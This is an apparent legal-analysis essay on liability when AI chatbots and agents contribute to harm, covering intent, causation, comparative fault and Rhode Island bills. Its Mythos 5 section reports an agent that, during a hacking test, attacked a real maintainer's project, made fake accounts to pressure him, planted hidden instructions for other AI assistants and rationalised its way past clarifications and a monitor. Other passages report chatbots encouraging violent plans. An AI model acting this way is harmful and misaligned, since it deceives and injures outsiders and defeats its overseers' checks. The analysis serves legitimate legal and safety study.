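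The attack also suggests that such agents might be hard to build. Some of the agents involved recognised that they were going too far and carried on, so teaching a model what the law forbids is not enough. The developer must also train it to stop when it cannot complete its task without breaking the law.

An agent that always obeys the law could still be tested for hacking ability, because hacking a practice target is legal if its owner has agreed to it. The agent could attempt every ExploitGym exercise at full effort and refuse only to break into somebody else's computers. A developer could object that it has to test what a model can do without restraints, and that a law-following agent would make such tests useless. This objection is stronger when a test is meant to find out whether a model will break the law, since testers would then have to remove the disposition that makes the test safe.

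### The neighbour case

The man attacks the woman himself in all three versions, so the gap for crimes without a guilty human does not arise. The chatbot was available to the public, so the developer could not argue that it was an internal prototype. In version 1, a duty to follow the law might not stop the model from confirming the man's delusion, since foolishly agreeing with someone is rarely a crime. In version 2, a law-following model might still answer a request that appeared to come from a novelist. The duty would matter most in version 3, where the model offered the man a plan. A human who urged him to attack the woman could be guilty of solicitation, so a model designed to obey the criminal law should not have offered it.

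## How can a court tell what the user and the model were aiming at?

A court can usually infer a user's aim from what he typed, what he did outside the chat, and how well his explanation fits both. For a model, the best available method is to run it again with some facts changed and see whether its behaviour changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a detailed experiment of this kind in October 2026, after an Anthropic model attacked a stranger's software project. The model usually carried on even with a statement in its notes that the target was a real person. This result is worrying, but it is weaker evidence that the model had knowledge in the legal sense than it first appears.

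### What a chat log shows about the user

Courts have always had to infer intent from the outside. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look inside. A chat log is better evidence than prosecutors usually get, because it is dated and word for word, and the user often wrote it believing that nobody else would read it. American courts generally admit a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them, and that party can usually insist that the jury also see the surrounding messages.

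A chat log is mainly evidence of what somebody typed. A man who asks for help with a violent scene in a novel may be writing one, hiding a plan, or finding it easier to talk about a character than about himself. Adam Raine's occasional claim that his questions were for a story suggests that distress and a hidden aim can go together. A false reason is somewhat stronger evidence, because the user must have had some motive for lying, but the motive may only be embarrassment. A user who rephrases a request after a refusal probably knew that the developer did not want the model to answer. He may still have been curious, since many people try to get round safeguards for fun.

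Suppose that one in 10,000 users who ask for a realistic assault scene intends to carry it out, and that these users are 50 times as likely as the others to ask when a real neighbour leaves for work. Of the users who ask for both, only about one in 200 intends an assault. After an assault, the court knows that this user hurt his neighbour in the way the chatbot described, so his claim that he was writing a novel becomes hard to believe at his trial. However, this hindsight does not help the victim prove that the developer should have identified the user beforehand.

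The best evidence of what the user intended is often outside the chat log. A court can ask whether any draft exists of the novel he said he was writing, whether he wanted details that no reader would need, and what he bought that week.

### When the conversation changed the user's mind

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) argues that chatbot conversations that each seem insignificant can together lead people to do things they would not otherwise have done. One of his examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin. It reassured him that he was not mad and would succeed in killing the Queen. Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to nine years.

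The chatbot probably encouraged an aim that Chail already had, although someone reading only those messages might think it gave him the idea. Earlier that year, before he began talking to it, he had applied for jobs that would have brought him close to the royal family.

Without outside evidence like this, a court can use the log to establish who first wrote an idea down and when, but not when the user first thought of it or what he would have done without the replies. Researchers can send the same messages to the same model 100 times and count how often it encourages him, but they cannot test his behavior in the same way.

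This gap matters less for his guilt than for his sentence and for whether the developer caused the injury. Criminal guilt depends mostly on what he intended when he acted, and that intention is still his even if a chatbot helped him form it.

Many users also write about violence conditionally. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacker argued that he had not intended to kill anyone because he would have killed only if a driver had refused to hand over the keys. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument, although Ashton notes that other courts have found conditional intent insufficient for some crimes. A user who writes that he will stab his brother if his brother ever comes home has something like the carjacker's intention, while one who writes that he would love to get even, if only he knew how, may have no more than a wish. If the model then tells the second user how, a court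 cannot determine from the log how firm his wish was beforehand.

### Direct and oblique intent in an algorithm

Ashton, then at University College London, starts from criminal law rather than psychology to define intent for a machine, because he thinks a definition based on precedent is more likely to protect programmers in court. He distinguishes direct intent from oblique intent.

Direct intent corresponds to purpose in the *Model Penal Code*. A system directly intends a result if it acts in order to bring that result about. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. It need not be pleasant either, and it can be a step towards a further goal. In an English case of 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

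Oblique intent covers foreseen side effects and roughly corresponds to knowledge. Under a definition the Law Commission of England and Wales drafted in 1993, a person obliquely intends a side effect if he knows that achieving his purpose would bring it about in the ordinary course of events. A man who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance therefore obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if the bomb is unreliable.

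Ashton expects AI systems to cause more harm as a side effect than on purpose, because a system that concentrates on one goal may ignore everything else. Oblique intent should also be easier to prove, since a court does not have to identify the system's exact ultimate goal.

Both definitions depend on what the system itself foresaw. Ashton thinks this is easier to establish for an algorithm than for a human defendant, because experts can inspect the algorithm's predictions. Inspection works well for a trading program that calculates the probable effect of each order, but less well for a language model, whose predictions about people are spread through billions of numbers. Ashton also acknowledges that some systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

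### Would it have acted differently?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, offers a definition of intent that relies less on looking inside the system. Under this definition, a system intends an outcome if bringing it about was part of the system's reason for acting. To test this, suppose the outcome would have happened whatever the system did. If some other action would then have served the system's goals at least as well, the system intended the outcome.

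For example, suppose an AI agent sells used cars. It gains 10 points for a sale and loses 1 point for a lie, because the customer may complain. A customer will buy a damaged car only if he believes it has never been in a crash. The agent scores 10 − 1 = 9 if it lies and 0 if it tells the truth, so it lies.

Suppose the customer would believe that the car was undamaged whatever the agent told him. The truth would then score 10 and the lie would still score 9, so the agent would have no reason to lie. It therefore intended to give him the false belief. Now suppose that, in the original case, the car's damaged brakes will fail and injure him. If he were going to suffer that injury anyway, the lie would still score 9 and the truth 0. The agent would still lie, so it did not directly intend the injury. If it predicted that the injury was virtually certain, the agent obliquely intended it.

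The simple version of the test fails when an agent has several reasons to act. A bomber who wants to kill two people would still plant the bomb if one of them was certain to die anyway, but he plainly intends both deaths. Ward and colleagues instead hold groups of outcomes fixed and look for a minimal group that, when fixed, removes the reason to act.

Nobody can read a large language model's aims directly from the model, so experts would have to infer them by changing the circumstances and seeing what it does over many runs. For that they need the same version of the model, its system prompt and a full record of the conversation. A court that wants this evidence may have to order the developer to preserve the model before the developer retires it.

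### The Mythos 5 replay

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, the company's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

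In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

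During the run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To find out whether this explained the attack, AISI's researchers returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, replacing the misleading descriptions and adding up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. A simulator then answered the model's commands, so nobody was at risk.

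Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section that told it in capital letters not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts, so it may not have sent malicious code in every run they counted.

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% for Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, did so in 0.3% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

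### Did Mythos 5 know?

The researchers also stopped the replay and asked the model direct questions. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So it had the information and could draw the right conclusion from it. A human who gave that answer and then carried on would almost certainly be acting knowingly.

The comparison is imperfect because asking about something draws attention to it. A driver who would say, if asked, that the school term has started may not think of it as he speeds past the school. When models continued the attack in the replays, they explicitly reasoned about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the models could have been similarly inattentive, which would look more like negligence than knowledge.

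Mythos 5 also often stated that the maintainer was simulated. An honest mistake of that kind rules out knowledge, even if it is foolish, but bad reasons can be evidence that a mistake is not honest. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reasons that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although it was 2026.

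Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and there were more of these reasons as the attack went on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". In a human defendant, it would resemble wilful blindness. But an actual belief that the maintainer was simulated would still rule out knowledge, and the replay is not enough to establish what, if anything, Mythos 5 believed.

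The replay also differs from the original incident because the researchers removed the words "persona" and "sim", which the model's own summary had contained in July. Their results suggest that better information would not have stopped the attack, but they do not prove that the model had that information at the time. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake is not a thief, even if he would have taken it knowing whose it was. The replay is therefore better evidence of a dangerous tendency, which matters for negligence and product liability, than of what the model knew in July.

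The evidence about purpose is mixed. The fake accounts are hard to explain unless the model was trying to get its code approved. A replay in which the maintainer accepted the code immediately would test this directly. The harm to the maintainer looks more like a side effect of the search for the flag. But one of the 16 clarifications stated that the attack would not lead to the flag, and an agent that attacked only to get the flag should then have stopped. Mythos 5 may have disregarded the clarification, since it increasingly stated, when asked, that the attack would help with its task.

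Anthropic's assessment called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote that to a jury, though Anthropic was assessing the model's alignment, not conceding fraud. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Mistaking real systems for simulated ones is much easier to excuse in those incidents.

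### Can a court rely on a model's stated reasons?

Much of this evidence comes from what the models wrote before acting, which may not reflect what caused their actions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify the reasoning they relied on.

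People also give false accounts of their motives, so courts compare the account with the conduct. The attack rates in the replay are useful here because they do not depend on the model's explanations. Those explanations are most dangerous when a court or a monitoring tool accepts them without checking. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

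Lawyers should also check whether they have the original reasoning, because some developers provide only a summary written by a second model. In the AISI replays, between 15% and 45% of transcripts with summarised reasoning contained refusals to continue, depending on the model. The researchers think the summarising model wrote these refusals. A jury could easily mistake one for the agent's own reluctance and conclude that the agent knew it was doing wrong.

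### What if the model recognises the test?

The newer Claude models attacked much less, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. A developer that offers a clean replay in its defence would face the same doubt.

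Conversely, a model may attack because it thinks nothing is real. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore weak evidence that it would knowingly hurt a real person, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

A replay with a simulated target is still good evidence if the model treats the target as real. The law similarly judges an attempted crime on the facts as the defendant believed them to be, so a man who hires an undercover officer to kill his wife has shown that he wants her dead. Except for GPT-6 Astra, the models in the 100 scenarios stated more often that the online services were real than that they were simulated.

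### Does a court need the model's state of mind?

Often a court does not need to know what the model was aiming at. A plaintiff who sues the developer for negligence or a defective design can use the attack rates as evidence without proving that the model intended anything. Even where the law requires knowledge, a court may consider what a human knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on an exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and upheld the trades. That approach suits software that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to Mythos 5, because the people who trained it did not write down what it would do to a software maintainer.

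Legislators could also replace the inquiry with a presumption, as a Rhode Island bill would, but English law shows the risk of making such a presumption too broad. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that a man could be guilty of murder if a reasonable person would have foreseen serious injury as the natural result of his act. Parliament reversed the rule in 1967, and Ashton cites the criticism that the Lords' rule had blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. The same criticism applies to the presumption Ayres and Balkin propose.

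The model's aim still matters under some proposals for AI agents. For example, a court could not hold a firm vicariously liable for its agent's fraud without some way to tell a lie from an error. A behavioural test like Ward's seems good enough for this. It can separate a false statement that depends on deceiving the customer from one that the model would have made anyway, though it does not show that the model has a mind.

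### The neighbour case

In version 1, the log would support the man's claim that he was frightened, since he never asked how to hurt anyone. In version 2, the log alone might look like a novelist's, so the prosecutor would rely on the attack itself and the absence of any novel. In version 3, the court would also need a replay, in which experts give the model the same conversation with small changes, such as a man who reacts to talk of revenge with disgust. If the model offered the plan only when the man seemed likely to welcome it, the model was probably aiming to please him, and the woman's injury was a side effect. The injury would count as obliquely intended only if the model had predicted that it was virtually certain, which would be hard to show when the man had talked vaguely about getting even.

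## How is the loss divided when both the user and the model contributed?

On 5 November 2026, James Gates sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT fed his estranged wife's delusions about him and then helped her plan to murder him. The complaint lists nine causes of action, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). No court has tested these allegations, and his wife faces no criminal charges.

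According to the complaint, as described in Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, Gates's wife first used ChatGPT for work and household questions and later asked it about her marriage. Gates alleges that it became "an echo chamber and amplifier" for her belief that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and her children with nothing. She allegedly asked about a poisonous plant, saying he might feed it to her. When she asked whether it would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT allegedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Gates also alleges it wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him and get away with it (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*.

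Gates fell violently ill in July 2025 after drinking sodas and energy drinks at home. He later found a handwritten note that listed drugs, marked some of them "lethal", and included a reminder to log out of ChatGPT. The authorities charged his wife with attempted murder and food contamination, but prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026. They could not prove an "overt act", and investigators lacked preserved physical evidence and medical records, according to 100.7 RDU's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police.

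If the allegations are true, the case combines a malfunction (the model confirmed a delusion) with misuse (a user obtained a plan for murder). The two are hard to separate because Gates's wife may have sincerely believed she was in danger when she asked about poison. A jury would divide the loss only after Gates had shown that ChatGPT affected the outcome and that her alleged crime did not relieve OpenAI of liability.

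### Did the model make a difference?

Gates must first prove that somebody poisoned him. He can sue even though the prosecutors gave up, because he needs only a preponderance of the evidence, but the missing medical records will weaken his case too. The dates of the conversations also matter, because nothing ChatGPT wrote after July 2025 can have caused his illness that month.

An injury can have more than one factual cause. Suppose a woman poisoned her husband and would never have done so without ChatGPT's encouragement. Her decision and the encouragement would both be causes, because the poisoning would not have happened if either had been missing. To win on factual causation, OpenAI would have to persuade the jury that she might well have poisoned him anyway, not merely that she chose to do it.

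The burden of proof can make the result all or nothing. Suppose that 20 of every 100 users in a similar state of mind would attack someone without a chatbot's encouragement, and 50 would with it. The encouragement then accounts for 30 of the 50 attacks, or 60%, so without better evidence each victim can argue that it probably caused the attack on her. If 30 users would have attacked anyway, the encouragement accounts for only 20 of the 50 attacks, or 40%. Every victim would then lose, although the chatbot led to 20 attacks. Nobody has reliable figures like these for chatbots, so juries will have to rely on evidence about the individual user, such as whether he was making plans before the conversations began.

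Sometimes a court can separate the injuries by cause. If a man would have punched his neighbour anyway, but a chatbot's advice led him to use a knife as well, the developer owes nothing for the punch. The jury would divide responsibility by percentage only for the knife wound.

### When does a crime or suicide cut off the developer's liability?

Even if the model made a difference, the developer can argue that the user's act was a superseding cause. Courts once accepted this argument for most deliberate crimes. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a derailed tank car leaked petrol into a street, and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire. In *Britton v. Wooten* (1991), the state's Supreme Court rejected any general rule that a crime relieves an earlier careless party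 of liability.

Most courts now consider which risks made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room is careless because the stranger might rob or attack the guest. If he does, the hotel cannot call the crime a superseding cause, since the risk of such a crime is the reason to keep the key from strangers. If the stranger instead gives the guest influenza, the hotel is probably not liable for the illness.

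A developer is in a similar position if its conduct was careless because of the risk that its model would encourage a deluded user to attack someone. If OpenAI should have guarded against that danger, Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother was not a superseding cause. But if a user asks a chatbot for dinner menus and then poisons one of the dinners, the developer is not liable, because the menus did not increase the risk of poisoning.

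The plaintiff still has to show that the danger was foreseeable. After the Florida State University shooting, Vandana Joshi said that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before (Fortune (2026)). Earlier attacks are good evidence that OpenAI could foresee that some user would turn violent, but a warning about a particular user is much stronger evidence. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that OpenAI flagged a dangerous user's account and then restored it. If the allegation is true, OpenAI would struggle to call that user's later conduct unforeseeable.

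Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that a manufacturer may be liable for a danger that somebody else adds later, if the manufacturer had reason to expect it. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which manufacturers supplied equipment for ships, such as turbines, and others later added asbestos parts. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could have a duty to warn about the asbestos. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that users are retraining the generator on sexual images of children.

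The comparison is limited because *DeVries* was a maritime case about equipment that could not function without the dangerous parts, whereas a chatbot does not need criminal users to function. A warning would also do little to stop a poisoner, so Sharkey's argument is more convincing as a reason to require safeguards than to require warnings.

Courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause too. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger became mentally ill after a train collision and killed himself eight months later. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for his death. But a jail or psychiatric hospital can be liable if it carelessly fails to protect someone it knows is suicidal, because it is responsible for preventing suicide. Many courts make another exception if the defendant's wrong caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist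 the impulse to kill themselves.

The parents in *Raine* want the court to treat OpenAI more like the hospital than the railway. Their original complaint alleged that the company "had the ability to identify and stop dangerous conversations" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). An ability to help does not by itself create a duty, and OpenAI did not have custody of their son, Adam. But OpenAI's rules on suicidal users make it hard to argue that suicide was an unexpected risk.

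Some courts see less need for such an all-or-nothing rule now that juries can divide responsibility by percentages. In *Barry v. Quality Steel Products* (2003), Connecticut's Supreme Court abandoned the rule for later careless acts but kept it for unforeseeable crimes.

### Who bears a share that nobody pays?

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each responsible person or firm a percentage of the responsibility. The third *Restatement*'s volume on apportionment, published in 2000, recommends considering what each knew and intended, and how strongly their conduct was connected to the harm. The model gets no percentage because it is not a person. Its contribution counts against a firm only if the firm was careless or sold a defective product. Otherwise the user may bear all the responsibility, even if the model helped a great deal.

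If the user is the injured person, her share of the responsibility reduces the award. Suppose a jury values her loss at $10 million and finds her 60% responsible. In California she recovers $4 million. In most states she recovers nothing, because her share is more than half. A few states, including North Carolina, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which even a 1% share can defeat a negligence claim.

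Some courts will not reduce the award if the defendant's duty was to protect the person from herself. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a hospital patient who had taken an overdose jumped from a window, and New Jersey's Supreme Court did not let those responsible for her care argue that she was at fault. If a California court followed that reasoning in *Raine*, Adam's conduct would not reduce his parents' award.

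An injured third party usually bears no blame, but she may have trouble collecting damages. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole award from any one wrongdoer, and that wrongdoer may then seek contribution from the others. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only their own share, and she bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. A violent attacker often cannot pay, since he may be in prison and home insurance generally excludes injuries that the policyholder meant to cause.

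California has combined the two rules since 1986. Defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only their own share of non-economic losses, such as pain. A jury can assign a share to someone the plaintiff has not sued. OpenAI could therefore ask the jury to blame Gates's wife for most of his suffering, and it would not owe her share of the non-economic damages.

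Gates may benefit if the judge applies the law of North Carolina, where he fell ill, because that state keeps full joint and several liability. But North Carolina does not allow strict liability in product cases, so he would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The choice of state law could matter more to him than many of the arguments about what ChatGPT wrote.

### Can a jury compare a crime with carelessness?

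Comparative fault developed mainly to compare one careless person with another. If a jury compares a rapist with a landlord who left a lock broken, it may well give the rapist 95% of the responsibility. Under several liability, the landlord would then pay 5% of the loss, and a smaller share if the attack were more vicious, although the lock was there to prevent that kind of crime.

In *Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation* (1994), a woman sued the owner of her apartment complex after an intruder raped her. Louisiana's Supreme Court refused to reduce the owner's liability by the rapist's share of the fault, partly because doing so would weaken the owner's incentive to protect tenants. Other courts do divide fault between a negligent party and an intentional attacker. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer of a California bar, and a jury found the attacker 75% responsible,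 the bar 20% and the customer 5%. An appeals court held that the bar owed only 20% of the non-economic damages.

Under the compromise in Section 14 of the *Restatement*'s volume on apportionment, the jury may compare the two wrongs, but a defendant liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort must pay the attacker's share as well as its own. If a state's courts adopt the rule, it applies even where the state otherwise uses several liability. The defendant can still seek contribution from the attacker.

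Defendants object that a firm with 5% of the responsibility could then have to pay the entire award. That is harsh, especially if the firm made one small mistake. But without the rule, a victim who did nothing wrong would often bear nearly all of the loss. The rule also applies only after the plaintiff has proved that the firm is liable, so it does not punish a careful firm for its customers' crimes.

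Section 14 fits a developer that failed to install safeguards against violent users. It fits less well if the model suggested the violence, because the developer then did more than fail to protect the victim. It would be strange for that developer to owe less, so a court that adopts section 14 should probably apply it to both developers.

If a jury finds OpenAI negligent over the Florida State University shooting, the company may have to pay the gunman's share of the damages as well as its own. Florida normally limits each negligent defendant to its own share. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where an unknown gunman shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park, the Florida Supreme Court held that the jury should not assign the gunman any share of the fault. The state's legislature changed this in 2023 for property owners and operators, but not for chatbot developers.

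### *Benavides v. Tesla*

No jury seems to have divided responsibility between a chatbot's developer and its user. The closest verdict concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer and brake but requires the driver to pay attention. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal (2026)).

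Tesla argued that no system of this type could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also said the name "Autopilot" exaggerated what the system could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

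The jury set compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Expert Institute. Tesla owed 33% of that $129 million, or $42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which McGee's share did not reduce. The total of about $243 million was roughly four times the $60 million the plaintiffs had offered to settle for (Fortune (2025)).

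Being bystanders helped the plaintiffs. As Marquette University Law School points out, most people killed in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves, and a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing in most states. Under the same jury finding, a third party can therefore receive a large award and a user nothing.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". That is true, but under several liability Tesla already did not have to pay McGee's 67% share.

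Tesla then appealed. In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the punitive award had no legal basis, partly because the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That finding is a weak argument by itself, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still cause only a third of a loss. The foundation's better argument is that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punishment.

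Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also supported Tesla, although he is investigating OpenAI over its user's crime. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reject the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief against the verdict with other business groups, lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

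Even if the verdict is upheld, it will not settle how to divide the loss in a case like Gates's. McGee was careless but did not want to hurt anyone, so the jury never had to compare an intentional wrong with a defective product.

### The neighbour case

Suppose that in version 3 the neighbour's injuries cannot be separated by cause, and a jury sets her damages at $10 million. Of this, $4 million is for economic losses and $6 million is for non-economic losses. The jury finds the man 70% responsible and the developer 30%. Suppose also that the man has no money.

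| Rule | Developer pays | Woman goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | nothing |
| Several liability | $3 million | $7 million |
| Joint liability for economic losses only | $5.8 million | $4.2 million |

Under joint and several liability, the developer can seek a $7 million contribution from the man, but he cannot pay it. If only the economic part is joint, the developer owes all $4 million of that part plus 30% of the other $6 million, for a total of $5.8 million. If the jury gave the developer only 10% of the fault, it would still owe $10 million under joint and several liability, but $1 million if it owed only its own share and $4.6 million if only the economic part were joint. These differences also affect how much a developer has reason to spend on safety.

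Because the man attacked the woman deliberately, a court that followed section 14 would make the developer pay the full $10 million, even in a state that normally uses several liability. The developer would owe the same under the new European directive if its product was defective. The same rules would apply in version 1 if she could prove causation. In version 2, the developer may not be liable, which would leave her with a $10 million judgment against a man who cannot pay any of it.

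## Which American bills and statutes make liability turn on intent?

No American AI statute in force seems to make a developer's duty to compensate an injured person depend on what the user intended. Rhode Island's legislators have come closest, with bills that would make a developer pay when its model does something that would be wrongful if a human did it and neither the user nor any intermediary was to blame. Committees shelved those bills. Texas has enacted a rule about the developer's own intent, which lets the state fine companies but gives victims no claim. Other proposals would keep developers liable for misuse they could foresee, or shield them from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

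### Rhode Island's 2025 bill

In January 2025, Representative Lauren Carson and two colleagues introduced H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). Senator Victoria Gu sponsored a matching bill, S 358. According to the General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu said the bill addresses accidental harm, in which a system "does something harmful that the user never intended".

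Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, helped design the Senate bill. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and hides what it has done, so even a careful user would not notice or prevent the theft. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to identify any precaution the developer should have taken.

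H 5224 would make the developer strictly liable to those victims. It covers only very large models, mainly those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and copies and modified versions of them. The victim must be a "non-user" and must show that the model's conduct caused her injury, and that the same conduct by "an adult human of sound mind" would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. The bill excludes defamation, so it would not help a suit like Mark Walters's.

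The victim must also show that no user or intermediary intended the model's conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. An intermediary is anyone who fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data), scaffolded it (built software around it) or otherwise modified it. This condition writes the distinction between misuse and malfunction into law. If a user or intermediary intended the conduct or should have anticipated it, the victim has to rely on existing law.

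Many torts and crimes require a state of mind, so the bill sets out how a jury should attribute one to an AI model. Jurors consider what state of mind a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had, and presume that the model had the same one. The developer can rebut this presumption, perhaps with a replay like the one AISI ran on Mythos 5, but it has to persuade the jury and cannot simply argue that AI systems have no mental states.

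This is narrower than the presumption Ayres and Balkin propose, because it depends on what a human would have intended, not on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. But it could still treat errors as lies. A human lawyer who cites a detailed but non-existent case has almost certainly made it up on purpose, while a language model may produce the same citation without aiming to deceive anyone. The developer would then have to prove that there was no such aim.

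H 5224 gives the developer two defences to strict liability. One applies if the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The other covers a "capabilities failure", in which the model performs worse than the user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful in a human. Both largely repeat what the victim already has to prove.

### What changed in 2026

Carson's second attempt, H 8052 (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2026), applies to AI systems of any size and counts anyone who trains or fine-tunes one as a developer. Users as well as third parties can bring claims, so it would reach cases like *Raine*, which the 2025 bill, H 5224, left out. It also covers "all injuries", whereas H 5224 required the kind of harm that supports an ordinary negligence claim. This would help Weil's phishing victims, whose losses were purely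 financial.

H 8052 also changed the condition on users and intermediaries. The model's conduct must be neither intended by them nor "a consequence of negligence" on their part. Under H 5224, a developer could argue that any user could have anticipated sycophancy, because many people know that chatbots tend to agree with their users. That argument would become stronger as the flaw became better known. H 8052 largely removes this problem, because a user who knows about a flaw is not negligent unless it was careless to use the chatbot in that way.

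The change to the defences is more troubling, because H 8052 makes them "absolute" and lets them defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes as well. In Ramakrishnan's example of the poisonous mushroom, the model reasonably relied on a bad database that the developer had connected to it. The user could ordinarily sue the developer for choosing that database carelessly. Under H 8052, the developer could reply that the model had behaved as carefully as a human adviser, and the user might get nothing.

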